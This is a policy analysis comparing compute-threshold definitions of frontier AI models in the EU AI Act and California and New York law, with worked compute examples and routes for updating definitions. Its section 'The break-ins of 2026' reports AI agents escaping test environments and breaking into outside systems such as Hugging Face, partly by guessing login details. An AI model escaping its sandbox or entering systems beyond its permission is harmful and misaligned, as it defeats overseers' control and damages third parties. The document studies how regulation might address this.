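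More unusually, the legislature acknowledges in finding (n) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Governor Gavin Newsom had raised the same concern a year earlier, when he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

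California's legislature plainly knew what it was leaving out and recorded a reason, but finding (n) does not oblige anyone to return to the subject. Its phrase "may be needed" sets no deadline, and it does not describe how anyone would recognise that the time had come. A state department must review the law's definitions every year, but the review is meant to keep "frontier model" matched to the frontier, and finding (n) concerns possible problems elsewhere. The American president at least had to report to the Senate each year on tactical weapons, whereas California only encourages frontier developers to report safety incidents involving models below the threshold.

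New York's original law covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Levi and colleagues, a model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendments removed that clause, along with a requirement that other frontier models cost more than $100 million in compute.

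Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her stated reason, that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This doesn't explain well why the distillation clause was dropped, since the clause concerned smaller models and was among the more specific parts of the bill, with its own definition and minimum cost.

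New York's distillation clause probably disappeared simply because the legislature replaced its definition of a frontier model with California's, which had no such clause. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, and the compromise adopted much of California's text. The ten findings in the amending act do not mention distillation. They follow California's closely, but leave out the remark about sparing smaller companies and the warning in finding (n).

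New York's legislature therefore knew about distilled models, since it had voted to cover them, but it did not mention or explain their exclusion in its findings. Removing the words that covered them probably narrowed the law, because the remaining definition depends on compute and people distil models largely to save compute. Removing words does not always narrow a law, as New START and missile trains showed.

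Governments also kept some of their own activities outside these laws. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes because, according to its recitals, national security remains the responsibility of the member states. California, New York and Illinois exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. New York's definition of a "person" covers only private individuals and nongovernmental bodies, so a government agency that trained its own frontier model there would not count as a frontier developer. The state also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, and academic research at accredited universities.

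### Wording that reaches forward

Officials first used the figure of 10^26 to cover future models. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, issued when no model on the market had passed it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold could therefore cover hundreds of models, although California's finding (k) refers to "the very most advanced" systems.

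Maldonado concludes that a fixed figure will cover too many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and prefers a definition based on capabilities, like the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. That comparison keeps pace with the frontier without anyone rewriting it. It would also cover a leading model built in an unforeseen way, as long as it was still a general-purpose AI model. But someone has to measure the capabilities and decide which models count as the most advanced. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a recent federal executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide what they are. The order itself doesn't define them by a number or a description.

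The phrase in the state laws most able to cover future training methods is "other material modifications". It follows fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the list of things that count toward the 10^26 threshold, so a method invented after 2025 could count too. But courts often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those before it, which here are both forms of further training. The modification must also be "material", a word none of the three states defines. Even a method that counts adds only the computation it uses, so a change that greatly improved a model but used little computation would barely affect the model's legal status.

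The federal draft instead uses "substantial modification" and defines it, but the definition makes the problem worse. It describes a significant change in how a frontier model is *deployed*, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That is a sensible trigger for a new safety report, but it is strange to include in a count of training compute, because some of these changes, such as publishing a model's parameters, involve no training.

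The definition is also circular. To know whether a model is a frontier model, you have to add up the compute from its substantial modifications, but only a frontier model can have a substantial modification. A court could probably get around this by giving "substantial modification" its ordinary meaning when counting compute. The FRONTIER Act kept the same definition and would give a Commerce Department official 180 days after enactment to write criteria for applying it.

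## Test the definitions on new forms of training and deployment

Compute thresholds suit a company that trains one large model in one long run, adjusts it a little and releases it. Developers now also train models on the output of other models, build on models that already exist, give finished models far more time to reason, and run them in teams. Applied to eight such cases, the EU, California and New York laws give these results:

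| Case | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Covered | Covered; missing procedure for the count |
| Distillation | Covered if the larger model writes enough of the training text | Definitional gap in California; probably a deliberate exclusion in New York |
| Models built from existing models | Covered if the new training is large; deliberate exclusion of smaller changes | Covered; missing procedure for deciding who the developer is |
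| Training spread over many sites | Covered | Covered; missing procedure for independent partners |
| Models that keep learning in use | Covered; missing procedure | Covered if the developer does the training; missing procedure |
| More inference for each task | Covered if the model's abilities qualify; missing procedure for testing them | Definitional gap for models below 10^26 |
| Teams of agents | Missing procedure for the team as a whole | The same, with a definitional gap if every model is below 10^26 |
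| Use inside the developer's own company | Disputed | Covered for large frontier developers; deliberate exclusion of smaller ones |

A case has a definitional gap here if it falls outside the rules for frontier models or models with systemic risk. All eight cases meet the laws' broad definitions of AI.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks.

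Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

This is more than seven times the European threshold, but it does not make the model a frontier model in California or New York. If the developer then uses 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total comes to 1.02 × 10^26. Both state laws count reinforcement learning, so the model becomes a frontier model.

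The model passes the threshold by only 2 per cent, and the result depends on which parts of reinforcement learning count. Generating the model's attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on them takes about six more. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, a quarter of the 3 × 10^25 reinforcement learning operations are used to generate attempts. If those operations don't count, the total falls to 9.45 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

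The natural reading of California's law includes the compute used to write the training data, since there would be nothing to train on without it. But the law gives no method for adding up the compute and no margin of error, and New York copied the definition. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and their estimates should be accurate to within 30 per cent. By that standard, nobody could say for certain whether this model was above or below 10^26.

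Some of the work behind reinforcement learning doesn't count even in Europe. When no simple program can grade a task, developers often train a separate "reward model" to do it, and the guidelines leave out the compute used to train that model. Epoch AI, in an article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, argues that the quality of these graders largely determines how much a model gains. (Google DeepMind develops large models itself, so it has an interest in how the law counts compute.)

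The same article gives evidence that an operation used for reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than one used for pre-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model scored 10 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71 per cent after it, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. But this advantage may not last as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that xAI used roughly 10^26 operations to refine Grok 4 after pre-training, apparently without much improvement. A legal threshold counts every operation equally, so it would understate how much R1-Zero improved and overstate how much Grok 4 did.

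### Distillation

Researchers call the smaller model in distillation the "student" and the larger one the "teacher". Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above teaches a student with 100 billion parameters, which trains on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

That is about 6 per cent of the teacher's total and below both 10^25 and 10^26. In the EU, the student would still count as an ordinary general-purpose model, with only the lighter duties. California and New York would not treat it as a frontier model. Their laws add up the compute used to train a model and to modify it later, but this student starts from fresh parameters and is not a modified version of its teacher.

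The European total also includes some of the teacher's work. The guidelines tell developers to count the compute that generated any training text that is not publicly accessible, including text they later discarded. If the teacher writes all 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 operations

The student's total is then 1.4 × 10^25, so the Act presumes that the student has systemic risk. The teacher would need to write only a little over half of the text for the total to pass 10^25.

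This rule is hard to apply when the teacher belongs to another company. The student's developer may not know how many parameters the teacher has or how much text that company discarded, and the guidelines do not explain how to find out.

The guidelines expressly exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's blog post, says, however, that smaller variants carry the compute of the original model. This reading has some basis, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. A compressed version of a large model might therefore inherit its status. The argument is weaker for a student with its own 10-trillion-token training run, and the guidelines' specific exclusion for the "parent" model also counts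 against it.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Both models were small by current standards, so the figures may not hold for frontier models. But Meta used distillation for its smaller Llama 4 models, and Epoch AI says the method is increasingly standard practice.

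New York's original law would probably have covered the student through its clause on distillations costing more than $5 million, though that depends on the price of computing. If a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second ran at half that speed and rented for $2 an hour, the student's 6 × 10^24 operations would take about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million. If generating the teacher's text also counted, the total would be $15.7 million.

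At $1 an hour, the student's own training would have cost $3.4 million and would not have qualified. A fixed sum of money buys more computing every year, so this clause would have covered fewer small students over time. If computing became 1.4 times cheaper each year, a common estimate, the $6.7 million job would cost $4.8 million a year later.

### Models built from existing models

Developers often start from a model that someone else has published. Under the Commission's threshold, a developer who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission chose a third because it expected that much training to change a model significantly, and it accepted that few modifications would reach the threshold at first.

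R1-Zero suggests that the one-third figure is too high for some methods. Its reinforcement learning took about a fifth of the original compute and greatly improved its mathematical ability. If a second company had done that work, that company would not have counted as the provider under the rule of thumb. But the fraction is only a guide. The Commission's underlying test is whether the change to a model's generality, capabilities or risk is significant, and an official could apply that test directly.

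Developers can also merge models by combining their parameters, which takes very little computing. The guidelines count the training of every model merged, so two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each would count as one trained with 1.2 × 10^26. California's law refers to "the original training run", in the singular, and to later changes to "a preceding foundation model". To determine whether this merged model is a frontier model, a court would have to decide whether it has one original run or two.

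### Training across many sites, and after release

None of the three laws depends on where training happens. Suppose a company trains a model at five sites, each with 10,000 of the chips described above, for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Together the sites do 1.7 × 10^26 operations, so the model is a frontier model. Each site does only 3.4 × 10^25, so the records of any one data centre would not show that the model qualifies, but the developer would know the total.

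The laws work less well when the sites belong to independent partners. Under the EU guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider. In California, ten partners who each contributed a tenth of the compute could argue that none had used enough to be a frontier developer. The model would be covered, but it would be unclear who had to comply, as with the two companies that train a model in turn.

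A model that keeps learning after release has no final total for training compute. The recital that explains the European count refers to work done "prior to deployment", which suggests that the count stops at release. The guidelines, however, tell providers to monitor compute throughout a model's life and to notify the Commission if the total later passes the threshold. California counts any later training that "the developer applies". Counting only its pre-training so far, the 400-billion-parameter model would need to train on about 12 trillion more tokens to become a frontier model.

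Continual learning also makes it hard to know when a developer must issue a new safety report. California requires one for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Each large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the law. This works for a company that releases updates every few months, but if a model changes a little every day, no single day's change may ever be substantial.

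If customers train their own copies of a model, the copies will become different from one another, and the developer will not have "applied" the changes to any of them. A model can also learn without training by keeping notes that it reads before later tasks, which doesn't change its parameters or add to the count.

### More computation for each answer

A trained model often does better when it has more time to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or to make many attempts and choose the best. Developers call this inference scaling. It does not change the model's parameters, so it does not add to training compute.

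Ord distinguishes between inference used in deployment and inference used in training. In deployment, the extra computation improves one answer and must be repeated for the next. In training, a developer uses the extra computation to produce better training material, and the improvement stays in the next model's parameters.

For deployment, Ord relies on estimates that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute. Ord's earlier version of the paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), turned this into a rule of thumb:

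effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

By this rule, giving a model 10,000 times the usual inference, an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), is equivalent to increasing its training compute by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10^24 operations would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27.

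The distilled student in the earlier example used 6 × 10^24 operations. With 100 times the usual inference, it would perform like a model trained with about 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. The underlying estimates are rough, and their full range runs from 6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26, so the student might not match a frontier model.

Every answer would also cost 100 times as much. That matters a great deal to a company with millions of users, but much less to someone with a single valuable or dangerous task. Ord points out that inference scaling increases the number of models good enough for misuse by someone who wants help with only a few tasks.

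The rule of thumb has limits, because many techniques stop helping after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and they work best on tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. But o3 was also a newer model with different training, so inference cannot account for the whole difference between them.

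*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper by Caparelli Piochi, argues from published results that developers can already reach frontier ability with models below the thresholds. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The paper also cites a finding that small models given longer to reason can outperform models fourteen times larger. R1 is a highly capable model below the European threshold, but much of its ability came from reinforcement learning, which counts as training. It therefore shows the combined effect of efficient training and long reasoning.

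California's law cannot cover such a model, because giving a model more time does not modify it. The EU's law can, because it also has a test based on capabilities. Ord adds that the code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take inference into account. But the EU has no rule on how much inference to allow when comparing models below the threshold. A model might match the leading models when given an hour per question but fall far behind them when given a minute.

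In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) asked whether governments could regulate inference. Ansari listed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and rated each on a four-point scale using documents published by four AI companies. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already had the basic technology in commercial use. But these ratings assumed a cooperative provider, and none of the methods was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that ran the models itself. A second person re-rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five, so the individual ratings are somewhat uncertain. The results suggest that a lack of technology only partly explains why the thresholds do not count inference.

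### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers increasingly run agents in teams, where one agent may plan the work while others carry it out and check it.

A team can do things that none of its members can do alone, but no one trains the team as a whole. A hundred copies of one model have the same training compute as one copy. California defines an AI model as a kind of system, so if a team combines three different models, each trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, someone could argue that the team is a single "system" with a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The argument is weak because the threshold applies to a model that "was trained" with that much compute, and the developer trained the three separately.

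Caparelli Piochi notes that one task may involve hundreds of calls to a model and that the combined inference can far exceed the model's training compute. This can be true only of the total across very many tasks. If the 100-billion-parameter student makes 500 calls of 10,000 tokens each for one task, it uses about 10^18 operations, so it would have to complete six million such tasks to match its training compute.

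A developer that tests a model only on single questions can also miss risks. Caparelli Piochi argues that such tests overlook behaviour that emerges when an agent combines many steps of reasoning with tools and web searches. In the paper's hypothetical example, a cybersecurity agent's underlying model seems safe when tested alone, but the agent can do much more once it can run code and look up newly published software flaws. The paper adds that developers do not systematically keep records of reasoning spread across many calls and copies of a model, so mistakes may be hard to trace afterwards.

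Laws that require a safety assessment of each model can miss risks that depend on how people deploy it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of their frontier models. A careful developer would test the models in teams, but the law does not require it to. If another company assembles the team, that company has no duties under SB 53 unless it is also a frontier developer. The EU AI Act's separate rules for AI systems would cover the team if people used it for a purpose the Act treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

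### Use inside the developer's own company

Developers often use their best models internally before selling them, and some models never go on sale. This matters more with inference used in training, Ord's second category, because a company could use it to improve its models a great deal without anyone outside knowing.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. It began with a model that chose moves by something like intuition. The developers improved its play by having it search through thousands of continuations before each move, which is a form of inference scaling. They then trained the model to predict the moves the slow search had found, so it could play them without searching. They repeated this cycle many times.

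After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, the final model scored 3,055. Most of the system's strength still came from inference, but the model alone now played at a professional level.

Nobody had used this cycle successfully on language models by October 2025, according to Ord, and it may work only where a computer can check the results. If it did work, the EU would count the compute used for inference toward the 10^25 threshold, because the inference generates training data. But Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only once the model is on the European market.

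The American state laws are clearer about internal use. California defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that keeps a frontier model to itself does not have to publish a report on it. But a large frontier developer's published framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the developer must normally send summaries to the state every three months. Smaller frontier developers have neither duty.

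The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as reaching the market if the model is used for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Act would therefore probably cover a company that used an unreleased model to run its customer service. It is much less clear whether the Act covers a company that is only testing a model.

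### The break-ins of 2026

That question became urgent in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

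Zhang (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When 'unreleased AI models' come into the law's view"), sets out the argument that the EU's AI Act does not apply before a model is released, based on three of its definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research before release, a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time. On this reading, the duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents begin only at release. Zhang regards this as a flaw in the law, which the drafters wrote with finished models in mind. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that other lawyers have also argued that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

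Others disagree. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside this requirement.

The Act itself offers some support for the broader view. A provider must notify the Commission once it learns that a model *will* pass 10^25 operations, and it can learn this before training begins. That duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. In its guidelines, the Commission also holds that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and that providers must assess its risks from then on. But only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

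The answer may depend on which model escaped. If it was a new version of a model already on the market, the Commission can treat the two as the same model, and the exemption for research before release no longer fits. If the company never intended to release it, the case matches the exemption's wording almost exactly. The hardest case is a model that the company was testing for a later release, because the notification duty suggests that the Act applies even though the model seems to fall outside the definition.

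The Commission has not accepted that testing is outside its authority. Its AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the requests public in October.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up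 to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

California's law plainly covers frontier models under test, but a break-in like these may not be a "critical safety incident" that the developer has to report. Three of the four kinds of incident require a death, an injury, or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage). The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that openly breaks into another company's computers and does modest damage meets none of these descriptions. New York's law was not yet in force.

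### Do the laws catch the largest developers anyway?

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that these gaps matter little in practice, because the companies that distil models, scale up inference and run teams of agents also train very large models, so the laws already apply to them. Ord partly agrees, since large models benefit from inference scaling too, and the most capable systems will therefore probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. Epoch AI makes a similar point and adds that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look.

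This is a good argument for using thresholds as an early warning. If a dangerous ability appears first in the largest models, regulators will hear of it before smaller models acquire it. It is a weaker argument that the laws cover everything important, partly because their duties apply to particular models. California requires a large developer's safety framework to cover its frontier models. If the developer distils one of them into a student model below 10^26 operations, the framework need not cover the student, and the developer is only encouraged to report incidents involving it.

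The reply also does nothing about companies that never train a very large model. Their models may become more important with time, as Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue. They compared a developer with a fixed budget of $1,000 with a leading company that increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit as chips and training methods improve, which together make a dollar of training about 3.9 times as effective each year. Prediction errors fall more and more slowly as compute grows, towards a minimum that no model can beat. With the paper's figures, the gap between the two developers' models after *t* years is roughly

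gap = *E* × (0.81^*t* − 0.66^*t*)

where *E* is how far both were from that minimum at the start. The small developer removes about 19 per cent of its remaining excess error every year and the leader about 34 per cent. The gap grows for a little over three years, to about 24 per cent of *E*, and then shrinks, because the leader has less and less left to gain. After ten years it is about 10 per cent of *E*, even though the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much.

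The model measures only how well a system predicts human text, and a small difference in prediction might still matter a great deal on a hard task. The paper leaves open whether the model holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let systems learn things that are not in human writing. The benchmark evidence is mixed. Among systems that cost about the same to use, the best had been catching up with the leading models, but among systems with similar numbers of parameters, the gap was steady or growing.

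## Choose how the definitions will be kept current

New START left questions about new kinds of weapon to a commission in which either government could refuse to agree, and the commission never announced a decision on any such weapon. AI laws can give the job of closing gaps in their scope to an official, an agency or a legislature. That choice affects how long a gap stays open and what a developer may do in the meantime.

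### Moving the European threshold

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10^25 through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power in an existing law. Under Article 51(3), it "shall" do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example after training methods or chips become more efficient. "Shall" normally expresses a duty, but here the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

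Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts the act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the act takes effect. A new threshold therefore needs three to six months on top of the drafting time, unless both institutions say early that they will not object. Either can also take the power away from the Commission.

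The European Commission can use delegated acts to change the compute figure, add benchmarks, and revise the Annex XIII criteria for designating individual models. It says in its published answers on the Act that it could also introduce additional thresholds. Article 97 lists every power in the Act to adopt delegated acts, and none comes from Article 3, which contains the definitions. The Commission could therefore lower the compute figure to cover more distilled models, but changing what counts as a general-purpose AI model would take new legislation.

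So far the Commission has studied the compute threshold but not changed it. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's research arm published six reports on general-purpose models in October 2025, including work on the compute thresholds. An internal note then listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

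Meanwhile, the EU's legislature had amended the AI Act itself. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. The full legislative process changed other parts of the Act before the supposedly quicker procedure changed the threshold. A quicker procedure does not help much if the people in charge of it are not ready to decide. The omnibus also had strong political backing, because it delayed and simplified rules that businesses had complained about.

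### Designating a single model

The Commission can also designate an individual model as having systemic risk without changing the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific advisory panel. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions in Article 51. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springflod's copy of the detailed rules, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*.

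The Commission can still use the criteria when developers keep their figures secret. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, it can estimate training compute from the training's cost, duration or energy use. It also considers the number of parameters and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets no deadline for the Commission to designate a model. Until the Commission does so, the provider has only its ordinary duties and can keep selling the model. After a designation, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

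Designation works better for an unusual model than for models made by a common method. If forty companies use distillation to make similar models that fall below the threshold, the European Commission has to make forty decisions, each based on an overall assessment. The Commission's *Recital 111* describes designation as a complement to the threshold, for models with capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the models the threshold covers.

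### How California's bill lost its update power

California came close to letting an official change the scope of its law. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models with the power to update the law's scope by regulation. An early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the state's attorney general, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved that version 10–0. Legislators replaced this power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology in amendments dated 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before the bill became law. The change was one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

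The change went against some of the advice in a report Newsom had commissioned from a group of experts after the veto. The group, whose report came out in June 2025, wanted policymakers to have ways to update the numbers in a law and "to change the metrics altogether". Under SB 53, the department can recommend either kind of change, including a definition based on what models can do, but only the legislature can make the change.

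There was a reasonable case against the attorney general's power, because it would have let the official who sues for penalties under SB 53 also decide whom the law covered. But legislators could have avoided that problem by giving the power to the Department of Technology, and they gave the department only an advisory role.

The California Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027 and every year after. In *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it invited comments on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" until 1 June 2026. As of August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed nothing filed under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

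Nobody has to act on the report. If a legislator turned it into a bill straight away, in January 2027, and the bill moved as fast as SB 53 did, it would take effect on 1 January 2028, nineteen months after the department stopped accepting comments. According to AGORA, SB 53 began on 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September, and it took effect the following January.

In 2010, the US Senate similarly insisted that significant changes to New START, such as special rules for missile trains, come back for its consent. The resolution drafted by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee applied the same condition to any new limit on missile defences, even one the treaty's commission had approved.

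The U.S. Senate and California's legislature both kept control over what the definitions cover and accepted that changes would be slower. The Senate had the better reason, because it was guarding against concessions that American diplomats might make to a foreign government in private meetings, which would have been hard to take back. California's legislature would have been delegating to a state official, whose regulations it could have overruled by passing another law.

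### Agency rules and new laws

In its September 2025 analysis, the California committee said the yearly report gave SB 53 flexibility that New York's RAISE Act lacked. The RAISE Act became the more flexible law in March 2026, when amendments gave a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, including the power to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", as Cooley notes. No California agency has a comparable power under SB 53.

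An agency can fill in details that a statute leaves open but normally cannot contradict it, so the New York office probably could not replace the 10^26 figure. It could explain how to count the operations that generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, that count determined whether the 400-billion-parameter model was a frontier model. Such rules can supply a missing procedure, but they can't extend the law to systems its definitions leave out. New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments for at least 60 days before adopting it.

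New legislation can change any part of a definition, but its timing is the hardest to predict. The AI Act took more than three years, from a draft in April 2021 to adoption in June 2024, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act. SB 53 took less than nine months, though it built on a year of debate over SB 1047.

| Route | Who decides | What prompts a decision | How long it takes |
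|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission's view that the threshold is out of date | Drafting, then usually three to six months |
| EU designation | The Commission | Its own inquiry or an alert from the scientific panel | No deadline |
| California's yearly report | The legislature and governor | The department's recommendations | About a year after the report, at SB 53's pace |
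| New York rules | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's own decision | Drafting, then at least 60 days for comments |
| New legislation | The legislature, with the governor in US states | Political pressure | From eight months to more than three years in these examples |

Under all five routes, a developer can keep training and selling a model under its existing duties until the change takes effect. New START treated the builder of a new weapon the same way.

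### Should the threshold rise or fall?

A regulator with the power to change a compute threshold still has to decide whether to raise or lower it, and more efficient training can justify either.

If the law is meant to cover the leading models, its threshold has to rise as their training compute grows. Epoch AI estimated that pre-training compute was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At a factor of four, a threshold of 10^26 set in 2023 would need to be 6.4 × 10^27 by 2026.

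If the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of ability, the threshold has to fall, because developers need less and less compute to reach that level. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that training methods become about 2.8 times as efficient each year, once the falling price of computing is taken out. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using

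10^26 / 2.8^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^24 operations

The two updated thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,400. These growth rates are rough and will change, but the gap between the two aims widens every year that the rates hold.

The official texts do not settle whether a threshold should track the most advanced models or the models capable of catastrophic harm. The Commission's published answers say it will continue to single out "the most advanced models", which calls for a higher threshold. SB 53 likewise directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition of "frontier model" at the frontier. But the California committee's analysis justifies updates on the grounds that a model capable of catastrophic harm may take less compute in future, which calls for a lower threshold. The department could follow the statute closely and recommend raising the threshold even as smaller models become more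 dangerous.

A fixed threshold will cover more models each year. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would pass the American threshold by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and adds that a category with hundreds of members no longer identifies the exceptional cases it was written for.

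Over-inclusion is, for now, more of a problem in the EU than in California and New York. In those states, the revenue test spares smaller developers most of the compliance work even if their models pass 10^26 operations. The EU has no such test, and its compute threshold is a tenth as high. A provider there can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to prepare the argument and an official has to assess it.

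The projection also doesn't show that most of the 200 models would be harmless. At the efficiency gains above, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 would be as capable as one that took more than 10^28 in 2025. It might be far behind the leading models of 2030 but still much more capable than anything lawmakers had in mind when they chose the threshold. Two hundred models may therefore be about the right number for a law meant to cover dangerous models, though it is too many for one meant to cover only the frontier.

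### Alternatives to a compute figure

Developers are changing what they spend compute on, so even a revised compute threshold could be a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI points out that revising the threshold would be enough if the only change were more efficient pre-training. Meyers and colleagues recommend that the EU's AI Office reconsider the role of compute thresholds altogether.

SB 53 gives the Department of Technology three standards for judging any replacement definition. A developer should be able to tell early, ideally before training, whether the law will cover it. The test should be simple, and someone other than the developer should be able to check the result.

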